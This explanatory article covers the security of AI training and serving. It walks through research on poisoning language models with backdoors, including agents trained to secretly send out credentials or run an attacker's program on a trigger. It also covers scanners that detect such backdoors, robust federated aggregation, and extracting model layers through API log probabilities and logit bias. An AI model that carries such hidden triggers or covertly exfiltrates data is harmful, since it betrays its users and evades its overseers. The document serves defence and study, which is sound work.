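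Sentry can check training data as well, which is awkward for an ordinary hash because training programs shuffle their examples and often mix several sources. It uses a lattice hash, in which the hash of two separate sets of examples combined is the sum of their individual hashes:

$$\text{LtHash}(S_1 \cup S_2) = \text{LtHash}(S_1) + \text{LtHash}(S_2)$$

The order of the examples does not matter, and a maintainer who removes an image can subtract its hash without reprocessing the rest of the dataset. During training, Sentry keeps a running total for each source and compares it with the signed value after the last batch arrives. The model has already trained on every batch by then, so if the two differ, the developer has to discard the work and return to an earlier copy of the model.

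## The 250-document experiment and the limits of checking sources

Dataset hashes and model signatures do not stop text that was already harmful when its author published it, and an attacker may need surprisingly little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues used the same number of poisoned documents, 250, to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

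### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so a fixed percentage becomes an unrealistic amount of text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model instead.

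The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, and so trained 72 models in total.

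Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents randomly through the training data. The backdoored model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

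They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model assigned probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens of a text, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores far higher than ordinary prose. The team had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the two scores. They counted an increase of more than 50, which corresponded to visibly damaged text, as a successful attack. Every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended above 200. The attack failed with 100 documents.

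### Why the count mattered more than the share

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As a share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, that is

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The shares differed by a factor of more than 20, yet the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

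Souly and colleagues did not establish why. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by additional clean text. The researchers also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments that include poison. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of training examples, and 250 documents scattered at random can influence many batches. If so, 100 documents would influence too few batches at any model size. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, however, so the minimum for this backdoor could lie anywhere in that range.

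The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs stays nearly constant as clean data grows, but it is not always 250. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin words. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour, again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. But when they put the poisoned examples in consecutive batches, Pythia needed about four batches of 1,024 poisoned examples to learn the switch reliably.

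### Poisoning through a fine-tuning service

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples to make it follow instructions or do a particular job. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack required. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

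$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so this one describes only their runs.

They then repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning API, which lets customers upload examples and receive an adapted model. Some of the uploaded questions contained the trigger and had German answers. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the model larger, reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. A backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests also worked, but it took more examples than with Llama.

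A customer who fine-tunes a model this way normally changes only their own copy, so the more likely attacker is someone who supplies part of the customer's training file, such as a contractor paid to write examples. The service can confirm that the account belongs to the customer and that the upload arrived intact, but neither check can reveal whether the 50 examples the contractor wrote are poisoned.

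### How long the backdoors last

Clean training gradually weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean text that followed the poison. The model also became less likely to react to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make an early backdoor harder to find by accident. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the success rate close to zero.

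Training aimed at the backdoor worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 such examples almost eliminated it in Pythia. But the researchers could write these examples because they knew which behaviour they had planted, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could not do.

Souly and colleagues showed that planting a backdoor takes few documents, but not that the backdoor would survive in a finished product. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is a much simpler target than stealing data, and that the result alone does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

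Further experiments support both the finding and that caution. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The poison taught the models to download and run an attacker's program. When it made up 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent issued the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts that contained a folder path with a certain company's name. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, it was 1.4%, in a single training run. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so these figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed.

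Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean training, which Souly's team had not shown for theirs. Hu and colleagues cite the earlier backdoors as having survived such training too, but the earlier paper's tests suggest they did not. A more complex behaviour evidently needed far more than 250 poisoned documents to work reliably. The new experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, because all the models trained on the same amount of text.

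*SilentCall* (2026) provides evidence on that question for fine-tuning. Its agents were trained to secretly send out credentials when the system date was in 2026, and the attack's success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the agents sent out credentials even without the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to limit the amount of poison.

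When an attacker tries to make a model worse at everything, the damage depends on the share of training text corrupted, so a larger corpus dilutes it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share *ε* of the training text and found that perplexity on clean text rose by roughly *Cεᵃ*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model and the stage of training. The near-constant document count applies to backdoors, which don't affect ordinary performance.

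### Why source checks pass the documents

If an attacker publishes 250 poisoned pages on their own websites, every hash and signature will be valid, because the text was harmful before anyone recorded it. Workload identity and attestation do not help either, because an approved program on an approved machine reads the pages.

Access control cannot stop this attack, because the attacker never requests access to the developer's systems. Records of origin still help after someone discovers the poison, because the developer can use them to look for other pages from the same source, remove them, and work out which models were trained on them.

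### Filtering documents and limiting sources

A filter has to judge the text itself. One that measures perplexity would probably catch most of the gibberish documents, because they contain hundreds of random tokens. Hu and colleagues designed their documents to be harder to find. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, and a filter could recognise these by their format. Others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a routine software repair. The prose version was harder to filter and also worked better, achieving the 92.7% success rate with folder paths in the largest agent, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations.

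How much a filter must catch depends on how much the attacker publishes. If the attacker publishes *M* documents and at most 100 may remain, the filter must remove at least this share:

$$r = 1 - \frac{100}{M}$$

To leave no more than 100 poisoned documents in the training data, a filter must remove 60% of them if the attacker publishes 250, 96% if the attacker publishes 2,500, and 99.6% if the attacker publishes 25,000. The limit of 100 comes from the gibberish experiment and may not hold for other backdoors. Even so, the calculation shows how an attacker can beat a good filter by publishing more documents.

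False positives do less harm here than at a gateway, where each one blocks a customer. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would discard 260,000 harmless documents, too many for people to review but only a tiny part of the corpus. The loss would matter more if the discarded documents were mainly computer code, tables or text in languages with little online content, which a filter can flag as unusual.

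Running a classifier over the training data takes a moderate amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. Running a one-billion-parameter classifier over the data of a 13-billion-parameter model would then take (2 × 1)/(6 × 13), or about 2.6%, of the training computation. A classifier a tenth of that size would take about 0.26%. The classifier runs before the model is released, so customers do not wait for it.

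A developer can limit how much any one source contributes without judging its content. Because the attack needs a constant number of documents, a limit set as a percentage of the corpus can be too loose. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a cap of 0.001% per website allows 2.6 million tokens, six times as many as the 250 documents contain. A cap of ten documents per website would force the attacker to use 25 websites, but this raises the cost only a little because domains are cheap, and the dataset would lose most of the content from useful large sites. Sites where many people write, such as forums and encyclopedias, would need limits per author, and attackers can open more accounts. A cap works best combined with a preference for established sources, which Hu and colleagues also recommend.

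### Testing a model before release

Ordinary tests measure how well a model does its normal work, which a backdoor leaves intact. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% across several benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for poisoned fine-tuning data. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against 11 of 12 open models in their most vulnerable configuration, while standard benchmark scores fell by at most one percentage point.

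Testers who search for the trigger directly are unlikely to find a rare one by chance, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² sequences of five tokens. A trigger that looks ordinary may appear only in the attacker's intended setting.

### Scanning finished models

Some newer methods look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. Microsoft researchers published one in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

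1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it write, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into short sequences, places each before ordinary questions and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

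The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so little attention (the mechanism by which tokens influence one another) flows from the question to the trigger. The answer becomes more predictable, and it differs from the answer the model would normally give. For a candidate *x*, the scanner computes

$$L(x) = \text{average over questions of } \left(\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\right)$$

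and a low total marks a likely trigger. The candidate need not be exact, because many backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 (88%) backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made models write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the fixed-sentence models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, and ICLScan tests how readily a model adopts a dummy backdoor placed in its prompt.

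| Model (backdoored copies) | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters (6) | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion (6) | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (12) | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Zero false positives among 13 models is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, 13 clean results would occur about one time in 18. Even at a rate of 1%, a website that scans 10,000 clean models would wrongly flag about 100 of them, and someone would have to investigate each one.

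The test models were also easier targets than a model poisoned through the web would be. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned them on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. The scanner's first step depends on the model reproducing poisoned text it has memorised, and a model that saw 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions may not have memorised them well enough. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers used different weights and a different final test for insecure code than for fixed sentences. An operator looking for some other behaviour would have to design a suitable test.

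The scanner uses only forward passes, the same computation a model uses to answer a prompt. If each of the 510 outputs ran to 500 tokens, the first step would generate 255,000 tokens, which takes just over four minutes at 1,000 tokens per second. Scoring the candidates takes additional time. A provider can scan each version of a model once before deployment, so the scan does not add latency to requests. BAIT can be much slower than the scanner because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

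Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several. The scanner needs the model's parameters, so a provider can scan a model it hosts, but a customer with only API access cannot. Microsoft also distinguishes this work from malware scanning, which finds malicious code in a model file but misses behaviour the model has learned.

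Attackers can make the trigger harder to reconstruct. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes backdoors that need both a phrase in the operator's instructions and another in the user's message. A scanner that tries one short string at a time could miss the pair. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

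Other methods give an investigator clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found words close to the trigger in a publicly available backdoored model, though none of them set the backdoor off. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but they already knew the triggers, which a defender normally does not. Suppressing some of the features also stopped the behaviour, so the technique may be more useful for studying and disabling a known backdoor than for finding one.

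If a backdoor gets past all these checks, the provider can still limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Their backdoored agent has to issue a command before it can cause harm, and a policy enforcement point can compare that command with a list of permitted ones or ask a person to approve it. This applies zero trust to the model itself. The check adds delay because it is on the request path, and it cannot help if the harmful output is only text.

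### Poisoned updates in federated training

Source checks leave the same gap in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals or mobile phones keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Mutual TLS can prove which hospital sent an update, and attestation can show that the hospital ran the approved training program. A dishonest participant can still feed that program poisoned data, and the resulting update will come from a verified sender in the expected format.

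The simplest way to combine updates is to average them, which gives every participant unlimited influence. Suppose ten participants each send a single number. Nine send 1 and an attacker sends 100:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{9 \times 1 + 100}{10} = 10.9$$

The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, is 1. The server can also clip the updates, reducing any value above a limit to that limit. With a limit of 2, the attacker's 100 becomes 2 and the mean is (9 + 2)/10 = 1.1. Real updates contain millions of numbers or more. A server can take the median across updates separately for each position in the list, or clip an update by scaling down all its numbers by the same factor when its length as a vector exceeds the limit.

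Clipping limits the harm an attacker can do in one round of training, but the attacker can attack again in the next. An update of 2 is too small to be clipped and pulls the mean up by 0.1 each round. The median resists this better as long as most participants are honest. But it can also ignore honest participants whose data is unusual, such as the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proposed a rule called Krum, which selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours. If there are *n* participants and at most *f* are malicious, Krum gives update *uᵢ* the score

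$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where *Nᵢ* contains the *n* − *f* − 2 other updates nearest to *uᵢ*. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example above, *n* is 10 and *f* is 1, so each score adds up seven squared distances. An honest update has seven identical neighbours and scores 0. The attacker's update scores 7 × 99² = 68,607, and Krum chooses a 1.

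Krum's guarantee requires *n* > 2*f* + 2, where *n* is the number of participants and *f* is the number of attackers, so ten participants can include at most three attackers. It also assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, which is not true of hospitals with different patients. If several attackers send similar updates that differ only slightly from the honest ones, Krum may select one of theirs.

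Krum compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of participants. For *n* participants sending updates of *d* numbers each, it takes on the order of *n*²*d* operations, while averaging takes about *nd*. With 1,000 participants there are 499,500 pairs, and Krum needs roughly 500 times as many operations as the mean. This slows each round of training but does not affect the latency of the finished service. Krum also discards most of the honest participants' work, so Blanchard and colleagues proposed a variant that averages several of the best-scoring updates.

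All these rules except clipping require the server to see individual updates, which can reveal details of a participant's private data. Many federated systems are designed to hide them through secure aggregation. In the basic method, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it:

$$(u_A + r) + (u_B - r) = u_A + u_B$$

The server cannot read either message on its own, but the random numbers cancel out when it adds the messages. In the example with ten participants, the server would learn only that the updates add up to 109. It could not distinguish nine updates of 1 and one of 100 from ten updates of 10.9, so it could not compute the median or Krum's scores.

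Participants can clip their own updates before hiding them, but an attacker can skip that step. The server can require a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is within the limit, which takes more computation and communication. It can also divide the participants into small groups and compare the group averages. If the ten participants in the example were split into pairs, four averages would be 1 and one would be 50.5, so the median would be 1. But smaller groups reveal more about each participant.

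## Copying one layer of a production language model through its API

Model extraction uses the model's answers, which sometimes contain far more information than the customer needs. Many services return probabilities along with a prediction or text. The model calculates each probability from its secret parameters, so a customer who collects enough of them can sometimes work out the parameters.

### Solving a model as a set of equations

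*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how few answers it can take to copy a model. At the time, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload data, train a model and query it over the internet. Google and BigML also let the model's owner charge other people for queries. All four services returned a confidence value with each prediction, to 5 decimal places at BigML and 16 significant digits at Amazon.

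The simplest target was logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability. With two features, that is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}$$

Anyone who knows *p* can undo the conversion:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$$

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. A model with two features has three unknowns, so three queries are enough. Suppose a lender uses a customer's debt (*x*₁) and income (*x*₂), both scaled from 0 to 1, to predict whether the customer will default. The lender's secret values are *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = −1 and *b* = 0.5.

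| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1. The attacker now has the lender's model and no longer has to pay for queries.

For the yes-or-no models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copy agreed with the original on every test input. At Google's minimum price, this would have cost less than $0.10. A model trained on a million records costs the same to copy as one trained on a thousand if both use the same features.

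More complicated models took more queries. Copying a neural network with 20 hidden units took 5,410 queries on average, and the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. The team also attacked models it had trained in its own accounts on the live Amazon and BigML services, using only features available to everyone and without bypassing authentication. The most expensive Amazon attack took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost $0.15.

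### Why the scores reveal a model's width

This approach does not scale to a large language model, which has billions of parameters in many non-linear layers and accepts only text, not numbers an attacker can choose freely. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to copy only the last layer. Nicholas Carlini, who had also led the study of expired domains, worked with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

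A language model first turns a prompt into a hidden vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this vector *h* by a large matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The result *z* contains one score, or logit, for every token, and a further step converts these scores into probabilities. In the first Llama models, the hidden width ranged from 4,096 to 8,192 and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000. The model calculates tens of thousands of scores from a few thousand numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

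A model with a four-word vocabulary and a hidden width of two is enough to show the effect. The table lists each word's row of *W* and its scores for three prompts. The column headings show the prompts' hidden vectors.

| Word | Row of *W* | Prompt A: (3, 1) | Prompt B: (1, 2) | Prompt C: (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
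| never | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the scores. In every row, the score for prompt C equals the score for A minus the score for B. A fourth prompt's scores would also be a combination of A's and B's, because any pair of numbers is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2). Each prompt produces four scores, but only two of the columns are independent, so the hidden width must be two.

An attacker can do the same with a real model by collecting more lists of scores than the model's width and counting how many are independent. Because of rounding errors, no list is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. This gave the width to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead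 of 768, because that model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

The scores also reveal most of what there is to know about the last layer. In the example, columns A and B form a matrix that equals *W* multiplied by an unknown matrix *G*:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\\4&3\\5&0\end{pmatrix} = WG, \qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker has the matrix on the left but cannot tell how it factors into *W* and *G*, because a model with a different *W* and correspondingly different hidden vectors would give exactly the same answers. Carlini and colleagues proved that this makes it impossible to recover the original *W* of a standard language model from its scores alone.

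### The attack on five OpenAI models

Production APIs did not return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also offered logit bias, which lets a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model using a certain word. The researchers could infer the complete list by combining the two features over many queries.

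OpenAI gave them permission to try the attack on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

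OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish the last two. The researchers copied the layers of only ada and babbage, to keep the other three models' parameters secure, and then deleted the data. After they aligned each copy with the original to allow for the unknown *G*, the typical error in a parameter was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, a random matrix was off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

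The last layer of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one. They left open whether this kind of theft is more dangerous than distillation. However, the layer's width gives competitors a clue to the model's size when its maker keeps that secret, and the layer itself might help with other attacks.

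Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of these lists dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Since developers usually choose a power of two, they guessed that the real width was 4,096 and that several hundred faulty responses had inflated the count. Known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, but width is weak evidence of a model's full size, because gpt-3.5-turbo could be much larger if it activates only some of its parameters for each token.

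### Least privilege for answers

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. The changes apply the zero-trust principle of least privilege to the API's output. A customer who wants a paragraph of text does not need the 100,000 scores computed for each token, so the service can withhold them. Enforcing this limit takes almost no time, because the gateway only has to read the settings in the request. The changes mainly hurt customers who had a good use for the removed feature.

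Providers can return fewer probabilities or none, but developers use them to see how confident a model was in a word and which alternatives were likely. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them to Google's customers in July 2025 as a way to build more reliable applications. Withholding probabilities doesn't completely stop the attack if customers can still adjust the model's token scores, because the chosen token then reveals something about those scores. But for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that withholding them would raise the cost of collecting enough score lists from $512 to $16,384.

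Removing logit bias is more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering complete scores without it. But customers use logit bias to ban words, keep answers within a required format, and imitate the effect of fine-tuning. A provider could replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let customers ban words but would block the attack.

A less drastic option is to let customers adjust scores or see probabilities, but not both in one request. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack was ten times cheaper when it used both features. OpenAI had already made a similar rule in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log probabilities with a setting that repeats the prompt in the answer. Customers who need both features for a legitimate purpose have to do without one or send more requests.

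Rounding causes customers little trouble but gives weak protection. If the lender in the earlier example rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, it would return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The attacker would calculate *w*₁ = 1.95, *w*₂ = −0.98 and *b* = 0.49, all close to the true values. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on their attack on models that choose among several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only the predicted class. Some decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, were harder to copy after rounding to three or four places. Storing a language model's parameters with fewer bits also introduces some rounding, but in the one case Carlini and colleagues tested, they found the width of a Llama model just as easily with 8-bit or 4-bit parameters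 as with 16-bit ones.

Returning only the predicted class protects simple models better, but users lose all information about confidence. Attackers needed about 50 times as many queries for yes-or-no models, or 2,050 on average, and about 100 times as many for models with several classes, or 26,000. Those 26,000 queries would still have cost only $13 at Google's minimum price of $0.50 per thousand.

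Adding noise to the scores makes the copied layer less accurate, but it also makes the probabilities less accurate for other users. The noise has to be the same each time someone repeats a prompt, because an attacker could average out fresh noise, reducing it by a factor of ten with 100 repetitions. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changes to the scores to conceal the model's hidden width while keeping the model useful. The changes are based on watermarking, which slightly alters a model's word choices so that software can later recognise its text.

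A provider can also change the model. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, appear 1,024 wide by adding random numbers to the hidden vector and extra columns to the last layer. The changes are too small to affect the answers noticeably, but the last layer needs a third more multiplications per token. A more thorough solution would split the last layer in two with a non-linear step in between, so that the scores no longer lie in a low-dimensional space. The second part would need more parameters than the square of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is over 10 billion parameters, more than many complete models have, and it would reduce throughput far more than any of the other restrictions.

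Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers may do better to leave the weakness unfixed. Each model's scores lie in a different space, which customers can use as a signature. If the space changes, the provider has probably retrained the model. If the scores change but the space does not, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. Customers could also discover that a company is selling access to someone else's open model under its own name. Finlayson and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the harm, since knowing the width does not help a competitor build a better model. Their argument is persuasive if only the width leaks, but it depends on the leak staying as small as it was in 2024.

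### What APIs expose in 2026

Access to probabilities varies by model and sometimes changes from one month to the next. According to OpenAI's API documentation page *Create chat completion*, the available settings can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. The same page lists shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 23 October 2026 for the gpt-3.5-turbo version that Finlayson and colleagues studied. ada and babbage were no longer available when the attack on them was published.

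Much of the detail about newer models comes from tests that developers reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum that was last active in March 2026. They reported that GPT-5.1 returned probabilities for up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and produced a server error when asked for two or more. A later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 succeeded. Server errors suggest a fault more than a security policy. Some other GPT-5 models rejected any request for log probabilities, with a message that reasoning models do not support them.

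Google's customers report similarly uneven access to probabilities. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers wrote that the feature had worked on Gemini 3 and 3.1 until the service suddenly began rejecting it. Another customer, in *Get logprobs at output token level*, reached a daily limit on requests for probabilities after only three calls. Such a limit is a form of least privilege too, since it lets a developer inspect a few answers but not collect millions. None of these reports shows that Google or OpenAI made the changes to prevent extraction.

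Many services still return scores. *What do your logits know?* (April 2026) notes that Google Gemini and several OpenAI models expose them for the 20 most likely tokens. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can return scores for any number of tokens. A company that hosts its own model with vLLM must therefore set a limit itself, for instance at its gateway.

### Later attacks on the same outputs

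Attackers can also use the scores to learn about more than the last layer. *What do your logits know?* describes simple classifiers that infer information a user might expect to stay hidden in the model. They did better than chance with only the top 20 scores and as few as 100 training examples. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing a hidden prompt, such as an operator's confidential instructions. The method needs scores for only as many tokens as the model's width, because the rest can be calculated from them.

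In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026), Chen and Gong showed that an API that hides all probabilities but lets customers adjust scores can leak the scores' absolute values. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered only the differences between scores. The new attack exploits the way computers round numbers when they add an adjustment to a score. It worked on all 128 inputs they tried with a small Qwen model in each of three common programs for running models, including vLLM. In a separate experiment, they copied the last layer of a small model from its choice of tokens alone, again up to an unknown matrix like *G*. They tested publicly available models, not commercial services, but the result strengthens the case for withdrawing score adjustment instead of relying on hidden probabilities.

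Even if an API returns only text, an attacker can use that text for distillation. The provider cannot withhold the text, because customers pay for it.

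## The distillation campaigns against Claude and Anthropic's response

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude language models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

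The prompts targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as writing code, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. The companies could train their own models directly on Claude's answers. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model, a program whose scores guide another model's training, by having it grade answers against a list of criteria.

The attacks continued after the disclosure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total.

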